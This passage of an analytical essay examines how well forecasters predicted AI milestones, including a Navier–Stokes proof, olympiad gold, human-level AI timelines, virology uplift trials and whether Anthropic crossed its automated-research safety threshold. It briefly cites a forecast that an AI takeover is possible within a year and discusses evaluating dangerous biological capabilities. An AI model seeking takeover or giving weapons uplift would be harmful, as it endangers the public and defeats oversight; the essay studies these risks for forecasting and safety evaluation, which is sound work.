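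Most of the LEAP panel's uncertainty was about mathematics, but some of it should have been about the formal requirements for recognizing a solution. The LEAP question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. For AI help to count as substantial, a panel of five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI.

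Mayland found the two-year rule and put his forecast for 2027 at 2%, since someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. His reasoning still holds, because even if the two years began on the day of OpenAI's announcement, the institute could not recognise the Navier–Stokes proof before September 2028. On the 2027 question, Mayland's 2% should therefore get a Brier score of 0.0004, the panel's median of 10% should get 0.01, and a forecaster who foresaw the breakthrough and said 90% should get 0.81. The institute may also miss the 2030 deadline, since it announced the Poincaré prize seven years after the proof was published.

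OpenAI has said it won't seek the prize money. That needn't prevent recognition, since Grigori Perelman was recognized for proving the Poincaré conjecture even though he turned the money down.

The Metaculus question instead requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Independence is hard to judge for both proofs. Several mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's agents, although *Daily Baltic* says they did not contribute as subject experts. Credit for OpenAI's proof is also disputed. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge has described guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end.

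The wording probably explains a minority of the forecasters' error. Even if everyone who gave the Metaculus median of December 2035 had allowed two to seven years for recognition, as if the Clay rules applied, they would have expected the mathematics itself between the end of 2028 and the end of 2033, which is still at least two years late. Journal publication alone usually takes less time than that allowance, which would leave a larger error.

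### Tasks in the surveys of AI researchers

These three cases are all famous successes, so a fairer test starts from a list of tasks written before anyone knew which ones AI would manage.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 replied. Each person answered questions about a random few of 32 tasks. Some named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The study fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. The group's even-odds date is the date at which the average curve reaches 50%.

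Here are seven of the tasks, with dates rounded to the year.

| Task | Even-odds date, as of 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | On time. The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Late. A leading research robot that year took about two minutes per garment |
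| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | Late. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but not the very best |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | About three years early, with OpenAI's Codex |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | About three years early, with GPT-4 |
| Beat the best Go players after practising on no more games than they have | 2034 | Not yet due |
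| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | More than 20 years early |

Five of the seven even-odds dates have arrived or passed, and AI met three of those five in time. That is about what would be expected at even odds, so the researchers as a group were not obviously too cautious about the near future, though five tasks can't establish much, and these are ones with fairly clear outcomes. The researchers were much worse at predicting which tasks AI would manage sooner. They expected robots to fold laundry four years before AI could write a decent essay, but the essays came first. They also expected the Putnam to take a quarter of a century longer than either.

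DeepMind moved on to other things after AlphaStar reached the top rank in StarCraft, so that milestone missed its forecast date for a reason that had little to do with difficulty. The same may happen with Go, where few people have a reason to build a strong player that learns from only a human lifetime's worth of games. The possibility that nobody will try makes an arrival date less certain, and that possibility doesn't shrink as AI improves. In July 2025 the olympiad traders were also worried that nobody would try.

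Later surveys by the same group asked about the same tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, in a survey that added seven new tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for even odds of success moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original tasks, and by about a year on average. Because a year had also passed, the average remaining wait shrank by about two years. But each survey had different respondents, so the shift doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

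The 2023 respondents gave all but four of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Two of the four exceptions were mathematical. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for the top journals by the mid-2040s, and of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by around 2050. AI solved a long-standing problem within three years. Another exception was wiring a new house, which respondents expected around 2040 and which electricians still do.

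### Steady progress or a late jump?

The table lists the forecast ranges for the three milestones that arrived. Nobody published a full distribution at every lead time, so the table uses the closest available data.

| Milestone | Several years before | About a year before | In the last months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, March 2016 | A hundred years or more (19 years before) | About ten years (22 months before) | The champion expected to win |
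| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2% to 58% by 2025 (3 to 3½ years before) | 43 months between quartiles for open-source AI (9 months before) | 85% falling to 45%, a week before |
| Millennium problem, September 2026 | Around 2050 (3 years before) | 88 months between quartiles for a solution by anyone (10 months before) | At least 15 years between quartiles for an independent AI (3 months before) |

Progress in Go seems to have jumped shortly before the milestone. Programs had been improving by one dan a year, but then a single program won every game against nearly all the others, and the old trend was no longer useful for forecasting.

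The olympiad looks more like steady progress towards a moving threshold. The best AI score was 28 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, a gain of seven points each year. Although the gains were even, the method changed from a specialised system that took days to general language models that kept to the contestants' time limit. Still, a forecaster in August 2024 who assumed slow, regular improvement from 28 points had good reason to expect gold within a year or two. The price of 69% was about right, and most of its later movement was noise.

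Forecasts for the Millennium problems moved as if the hazard were constant, while the evidence suggested that AI was getting closer. Between late 2024 and September 2026, the FrontierMath record rose from 2% to 98%, AI got full marks at the olympiad, and AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions before the Navier–Stokes result. This single sequence could be coincidence, but it suggests that forecasters should have moved the date earlier as these results came in, and on Metaculus they moved it later. When an interviewer asked Mayland whether mathematics benchmarks were a useful guide to the Millennium question, he said he didn't know.

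Extending a trend would have given a better forecast than the median of 2035, but one still more than a year too late. Wei says olympiad problems take top humans about 100 minutes each. A commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* estimated that the hardest research problems in mathematics take between 100 and 1,000 times as long, which is roughly 7 to 10 doublings. At four to seven months per doubling from July 2025, AI would have reached those problems between late 2027 and mid-2031. OpenAI's 10,000 agents may explain part of the gap, because a scale based on how long one person takes doesn't account for many agents working on a problem at once.

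## Have forecasts of human-level AI narrowed?

Since 2016, forecasters' ranges for when human-level AI will arrive have narrowed a lot in years, but hardly at all relative to the time they think is left. Nobody can check yet whether the forecasts have become more accurate, because by most definitions human-level AI hasn't arrived.

### Researchers, Metaculus and the expert panel

The longest record comes from the surveys of AI researchers, which also asked about human-level AI. They defined it as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2061. By 2022 that date had moved only to 2060, but in 2023 it moved to 2047. Different people answered each time, but the timing suggests that the success of ChatGPT and similar models moved the date.

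Metaculus has two questions about when general AI will arrive. On 30 October 2025, the crowd forecast 17 October 2027 for the easier one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). For the harder one, which also requires skill with robots, the median forecast was June 2033, and the range shown beside it (apparently the quartiles) was October 2028 to June 2045. In 2020, the median for the harder question was about 50 years away.

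The upper ends of the ranges are hard to compare over time because many researchers' answers extend into later centuries, so the table covers only the part of each range before the median.

| Forecasters | Early date | Median | Years between them | Years from forecast to median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | 2025 (10% chance) | 2061 | 36 | 45 | 0.8 |
| Researchers, 2023 | 2027 (10%) | 2047 | 20 | 24 | 0.8 |
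| Metaculus, December 2024 | 2027 (25%) | 2031 | 4 | 6 to 7 | 0.6 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 2028 (25%) | June 2033 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 11 | 24 | 0.5 |

Between 2016 and 2023, the researchers' forecast range shrank from 36 years to 20, but only in proportion to the expected wait. Uncertainty about the speed of progress produces this pattern. Forecasters came to think human-level AI was closer without becoming any surer of the pace. On Metaculus, the median forecast moved about two years later over ten months, so the expected wait grew by about a year and the range grew with it.

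In October 2025, the interquartile range of Metaculus's forecast was nearly 17 years, or 2.2 times the time left until its median date. For the LEAP experts, the ratio was 1.1. But the experts' dates assume that general AI arrives this century, and Forecasting Research reports that the median expert gave this only an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' quartiles would be roughly 2042 and 2090 and their median in the late 2050s, making the range almost half a century, or about one and a half times the time left until the median. This estimate is rough because it combines the median answers to two questions and spreads the probability evenly between quartiles. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival this century, and their median date assuming it does arrive was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'.

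Comparing these groups' forecasts is risky because their definitions differ. LEAP's covers only non-physical work, while the researchers' covers every task. The wording can affect forecasts more than anything researchers learned between surveys. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) notes that the 2023 survey's median was 2047 for machines being able to do every task and 2116 for all occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view.

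### One person's doubt and a crowd's disagreement

A crowd's forecast range can be wide because each member is unsure or because the members disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measures these two causes separately. It fits a distribution to each expert's stated quartiles, averages the distributions, and uses the law of total variance to split the variance of the combined distribution into the average variance within each expert's distribution and the variance between the experts' means.

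On the questions in the first three surveys that let people state a range, experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for 49% of the variance, and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%. Those surveys didn't include the question about when general AI will arrive. If every expert became completely certain of their own best guess, the standard deviation of their combined forecasts would fall by only 29%. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37% of the variance.

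A crowd's range can stay wide while its members' ranges narrow. Suppose half of a crowd expects human-level AI in 2040 and half in 2060, and each person's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 years. The crowd's combined forecast then has a standard deviation of about 14 years. Some years later, the first half expects it in 2030 and the second in 2056, and each person's standard deviation has halved to 5 years. The crowd's standard deviation is still about 14 years because the two groups' forecasts are now further apart.

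Some evidence suggests that experts' views are converging. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The gap between the average expert and the average superforecaster narrowed from 0.36 of a level to 0.17, while the public fell further behind both. Individual experts were still very uncertain, though, giving level 8 an average probability of only 35%.

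### The case for a wide range

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that everyone should have a wide range of dates for the arrival of transformative AI. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His own median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people disagree. A narrow range implies that people who disagree with you are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly than you are, even though they often will be. His second is that even forecasters known for naming early dates have wide ranges. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known of the people behind *AI 2027*, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within about a year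 and another 10% that it would take more than 25. His most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard "four years" would badly misunderstand this forecast, and that "no idea when it will happen" would be a better summary, though it understates how much the forecast contains.

But disagreement doesn't always justify a wide range. Suppose a milestone's date depends on chip supply and on research, and each independently shifts it by a standard deviation of two years. One forecaster knows exactly what will happen with chips but nothing about research, and the other is in the opposite position. Each is typically wrong by two years and reports that much uncertainty, so both are well calibrated. Averaging their distributions gives a standard deviation of 2.4 years, but the average of their best guesses is typically wrong by only 1.4.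 The averaged distribution is too wide because each forecaster knows something the other doesn't. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their pooled distributions.

Ord's argument depends on why people disagree. He suggests that experts from different fields bring different evidence, which would favour a narrower range than the pooled one. But in LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a significant difference, not much more than chance would produce. If the disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions that nobody can yet test, a wide range is reasonable.

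### The AI Futures Project's year

The best record of individuals revising their forecasts comes from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts was 2029 in 2021, and Lifland's was 2060. By January 2026 their medians were the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, which reduced the gap from 31 years to four. Nearly all of the convergence came from Lifland moving his forecast earlier, partly because AI had scored higher on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks than he had predicted.

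That same winter, a reader asked whether the project's uncertainty about its first major milestone should fall over the coming year. One of the forecasters replied that "in expectation it should go down or else we're messing something up", as the law of total variance implies. The forecaster added that uncertainty could easily go up if progress proved slow, since the probability would then spread over more distant years, as it does when a wait is heavy-tailed.

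The milestone was an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The medians below come from the April and August updates.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Gap | Lifland's wait divided by Kokotajlo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | About 2 years | 1.6 |
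| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | 2 years | 1.9 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | 2.2 years | 2.7 |

Both men moved their forecasts earlier, but the gap between them stayed at about two years, so it grew relative to the time left. When a reader pointed out the same pattern in their forecasts for AI at top experts' level, Lifland objected that ratios exaggerate the divergence. He argued that much the same action would be appropriate if one median were a day away and the other ten days. He thought the right measure was somewhere between the ratio and the difference, but still found the lack of convergence somewhat concerning.

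The ranges also differed greatly in width. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the August update, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, a little over three years. Halstead's spanned 23 years, and Lifland's spanned 43, from June 2027 to October 2070. All three ranges began within five months of each other, so the forecasters differed almost entirely on how late the milestone might come.

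Part of the uncertainty was about the present. The project's favourite simple method starts from how much AI already speeds up programmers and assumes that the extra speed doubles at a steady rate:

months left = doubling time × log₂((final speed-up − 1) / (current speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2 times, a final speed-up of 20 times and a doubling time of 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. But he treated 1.04 times as roughly the lowest plausible value for the current speed-up, based on a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, and an internal survey at Anthropic had averaged 4 times. Using 1.04 in the formula moves the date to the spring of 2030, and using 4 moves it to September 2027. Uncertainty about how much AI was speeding up programmers that summer could therefore move the date by two and a half years, even among people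 who agreed about the future.

### November 2026

In August, Lifland and colleagues felt "somewhat more confident", partly because three different methods had given similar dates. Less than three months later, METR published an assessment of Anthropic in which it estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In the project's August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

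One such surprise doesn't prove that the August ranges were too narrow, especially since METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. But agreement between the three methods was evidently weak grounds for confidence, because the same people had chosen the inputs to all three.

All of the update's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The project's methods give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, which is still a wide spread for something expected in about a year.

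News that makes an early date for a milestone more likely can also increase uncertainty about whether AI will reach it by then. The authors give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Lifland's August forecast for the easier coding milestone implies that he would have put this chance below about 20% at the time. The variance of his yes-or-no forecast therefore rose from at most 0.16 to at least 0.23.

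Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. These forecasts are mostly shorter, but not necessarily narrower relative to the time left.

The economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but by late November he thought people were revising their views too quickly. His main objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), is that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually argue that AI will need data from other fields that better AI research can't supply, so METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. This reading of the evidence seems right, and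 it explains how both sides could accept the same measurement and still be years apart on when human-level AI will arrive.

### Vague milestones

Ord compares general AI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for when they will enter the cloud, but once they are climbing through thickening mist, they can't say exactly when they entered it. Some people already argue that today's AI is general AI, while Ord would set the bar a little higher. On this view, the date of general AI becomes harder to state precisely as it approaches, because of the unknown threshold described earlier.

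One reader objected that Ord's own milestone has the same problem, because people could argue for years about whether AI "could take over", much as they already argue about general AI. The reader said forecasters who want a useful debate should choose something measurable. Ord replied that he knew of no measurable definition that would serve his purpose, which is to know the deadline for certain work. If the milestone were "AI can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs", forecasters would have to work out how its date relates to the one that matters. They would also struggle with the last few jobs, which humans might keep doing for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities.

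Both are partly right, because a precise definition moves some of the uncertainty into the gap between the measurable milestone and the one that matters. Forecasters can be scored on the measurable milestone, and their uncertainty about it ends when it arrives, but the gap may be as uncertain as ever. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for one such gap, from weakly general AI to the first superintelligence, was 33 months, with a range from 9 months to more than 11 years. If the first milestone arrived tomorrow and everyone agreed that it had, a crowd with those views would still have a ten-year range for the second.

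## Can evaluators tell when a dangerous capability has arrived?

Evaluators often can't tell whether a dangerous capability has arrived, even months afterwards. They can usually tell whether an AI model has passed a test, but not whether it gives people the dangerous ability the test stands for. Weather forecasters also start from imperfect measurements of current conditions, but they know by the next day whether it rained. In November 2026, people who had studied much of the same evidence still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own safety thresholds.

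### A virology test passed years early

Between December 2024 and February 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this only after 2030, at least five years away, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, two to four months after the predictions.

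Some of this error came from uncertainty about the present, because respondents were predicting when AI would match teams of virologists before anyone knew how well those teams would do. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, explains that the researchers measured the human teams only after the survey had shown how much the comparison mattered. Without that measurement, nobody would have known that AI had passed the milestone.

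The comparison mattered because the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Taken literally, o3's result should have multiplied the estimate by five, but it apparently didn't. In a later survey of 77 people, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median estimate of the risk of such an outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The panels were different and the definitions differed slightly, and some respondents may not have heard about o3 or may have been counting on safeguards. Still, people seem to have been less worried by the score once AI had achieved it than when it was hypothetical.

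### Much less help in the laboratory

Parry and colleagues' survey was mainly about a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that stand in for the work of building a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best AI models of the time, with safety filters turned off, while the rest had only the internet. The main measure was the share of each group that completed three core tasks.

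| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76 people) | 5.2% (4 of 77 people) |

This time forecasters greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, and the forecasters who knew most about viruses were the least accurate. With 4 successes out of 77, the plausible range for the true rate is roughly 2% to 13%, far below 27%.

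It is less clear that the forecasters overestimated how much AI raises the success rate in relative terms. Their median forecasts implied that people with AI would succeed 2.25 times as often as people without it. The observed ratio was 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five of the trial's tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.3, which is closer to that estimate than the superforecasters' ratio of 2.

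Other results suggest AI did help somewhat. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

### How a test score and real help come apart

Novices score much higher on tests when they have AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial run entirely on computers, novices with AI scored 0.277 on the same virology test, more than five times the 0.051 scored by novices without it. Across all the tests in that trial, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. But a laboratory trial couldn't detect any increase in the number of novices who finished the work when they had AI.

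One reason is that a test question already states the problem. In a laboratory, someone has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge whether the answer makes sense, and then do the work by hand. Participants in the Active Site trial got usable instructions for some tasks, but on one task the models often gave wrong answers that beginners had trouble spotting. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

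Another reason is that a long job has several steps, and help with one of them can barely change the number of people who finish the whole job. Suppose beginners have a 55% chance of completing the first of three tasks, 40% for the second and 30% for the third. (Only the first figure resembles the trial's.) If success on each task is independent, 6.6% will complete all three. If AI raises the first figure to 69% and doesn't change the others, 8.3% will, which is about one more person in a group of 77.

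A trial of this size can't reliably detect such a small difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold improvement on 6.6%, each group would need about 1,500 people, roughly twenty times as many as it had. About 105 per group would have been enough to detect the jump from 12% to 27% that forecasters expected. Given the trial's results, a very large benefit to beginners in mid-2025 is unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

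The result was also out of date when it appeared. Hong and colleagues published it on 18 February 2026, six months after the last laboratory session. At the doubling time METR measured for models since 2023, task time horizons would have grown about 2.6-fold in those six months. A multiple-choice test takes far less time to run, but it measures the danger less directly.

Experts may be a greater concern than beginners. In a 2026 trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, experts with doctorates scored 0.64 on written plans when they had AI, against 0.37 with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. This more recent trial tested planning, not laboratory work. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps experienced biologists.

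Respondents' forecasts moved much closer together after they saw the Active Site results. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was that 7% of the AI group would succeed, and half of the respondents said between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, that range is about one person wide, whereas chance alone would typically move the result by about 3 percentage points. Individual respondents may have been more uncertain than this, since the range shows only how much their best guesses differed. But their agreement is a poor reason for confidence about 2026, because it came from one small trial of models that developers have since replaced. Parry and colleagues also point out that benchmark scores have been outpacing most near-term forecasts.

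### Forecasting a company's own risk rating

Some forecasters have tried to predict when a company will *declare* that a danger has increased. AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked about the four risk areas that OpenAI then rated as low, medium, high or critical.

| Risk area | Rise in question | Median probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | It rose |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | It rose |
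| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | It rose |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category in April |

On the three questions that have resolved, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but the same people did much better when forecasting benchmark scores. The fourth question shows that a company can remove a threshold before anyone reaches it, which adds a risk to forecasting company thresholds.

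The biological rating would rise to high if a model either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Respondents argued that models would struggle to help experts in this way, and they appear to have been right. They also doubted that models would meaningfully help people with basic training. Epoch AI counts this as a mistake because GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard.

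This seems hard to reconcile with the Active Site trial, in which beginners got little measurable help from the models available that summer. GPT-5.2 was newer, which may explain some of the difference. But the survey question depended on OpenAI's rating, and a company may raise a rating because it can't show that a model is safe, even if it hasn't shown that the model is dangerous. A forecaster could therefore be right about what beginners can do in a laboratory and still lose points on the question.

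### When the tests run out of hard tasks

Tests of software skill have a simpler problem: the best models solve most of the tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails. Otherwise it must extend its fitted curve to lengths it hasn't tested.

In METR's model, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by a fixed amount *k* each time tasks get twice as long. If a model solves a share *p* of the tasks of length *L*, its 50% task time horizon *H* is given by

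log₂(H/L) = ln(p/(1 − p)) / k

Suppose the twenty longest tasks in a test take 16 hours each. The table shows the horizon this formula gives for three plausible-looking values of *k*.

| Longest tasks solved | k = 0.8 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 16 of 20 | 53 hours | 79 hours | 177 hours |
| 19 of 20 | 205 hours | 480 hours | 2,600 hours |
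| 20 of 20 | No upper limit | No upper limit | No upper limit |

The steepness of the curve doesn't affect the estimated horizon when the model solves half of the longest tasks, but when it solves 19 of them, the horizon could be five working weeks or more than a working year, depending on the steepness. Luck also matters more, because one more success would remove the upper limit on the estimate.

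METR's actual estimates have a milder form of this weakness. METR found that its curve depends heavily on how models perform on very easy tasks, which tends to make the fitted slope too shallow. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. An error of that size in the 80% horizon equals most of the growth that LEAP's experts expected between April and December 2026.

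METR's error bars used to extend about a factor of 2 in each direction, or two doublings from bottom to top. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is 3.5 doublings wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate is about 12 hours and the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. Most of that width is above the estimate, since the top is 5.5 times the estimate and the bottom is less than half of it. The top is also more than twice as long as any task in the suite, none of which exceeded 30 hours.

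At a doubling time of 131 days, 3.6 doublings take about 16 months. So in February 2026, even a forecaster who knew the future pace exactly could have been wrong by many months about when AI would reach a given horizon, just because nobody knew how good Opus 4.6 was.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, because an odd task tends to affect them all similarly. Understanding AI observed that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models but that nobody could say by how much, so it was unclear whether the apparent acceleration was real. This is a problem for safety thresholds, which usually depend on an absolute level of ability.

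METR had the same problem with Claude Mythos 5 in June. The longer tasks in METR's November suite reduce this source of doubt, but most of their human completion times are estimates, which adds another.

Trials of how much AI speeds up real work can also fail as AI improves. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), its trial with software developers became unreliable because some declined to take part and others withheld tasks. Such a trial needs people who will do half of their tasks without AI, and those whom AI helps most are presumably the least willing.

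### Declaring a threshold under doubt

A company can decide in advance what to do if it can't measure a capability precisely. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, as a precaution, against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to require these safeguards, but it could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models.

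The Active Site trial, which began the following month, doesn't show that this was a mistake. The upper limit of its estimate was a 2.6-fold improvement, which would be substantial help, and precautions are meant to address the upper end of the range. But with this kind of declaration, a company can announce a threshold well before the ability arrives, if it arrives at all.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, AI must plausibly account for much of it, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

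Here are the main judgements about the second route during 2026.

| Date | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Acceleration by a factor of less than 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | About twice the earlier pace; the July models may already have crossed the threshold |
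| 6 November | Cotra | Already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amendment | Met, because of what the company expects from future models and its overall pace |

The last two entries don't contradict each other, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole. But the arrival dates in the table still range from July to some time after November, even though they all come from people discussing the same threshold at the same company.

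#### Was it 1.9 or 2?

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one leading indicator in Anthropic's private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have described that better than "less than two", but Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

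No existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its main estimate for October 2026, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a probability distribution gives roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

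The ratio also depends on Anthropic's earlier pace, since a slow spell before October 2025 would make the later pace look more impressive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. So evaluators can be unsure whether a threshold has been crossed because they are unsure how fast earlier progress was.

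Besides using the index, METR spent eleven weeks holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. It neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself. Even with this evidence, the team did not all agree about the doubling. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

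#### Twelve times faster, or twice?

People also mean different things when they talk about AI speeding up research. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how overall progress could still be only twice as fast.

Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of it, and the growth of computing power stays the same. For the total to double from 1 to 2, the contribution from better methods must rise from ½ to 1½, which is three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, then

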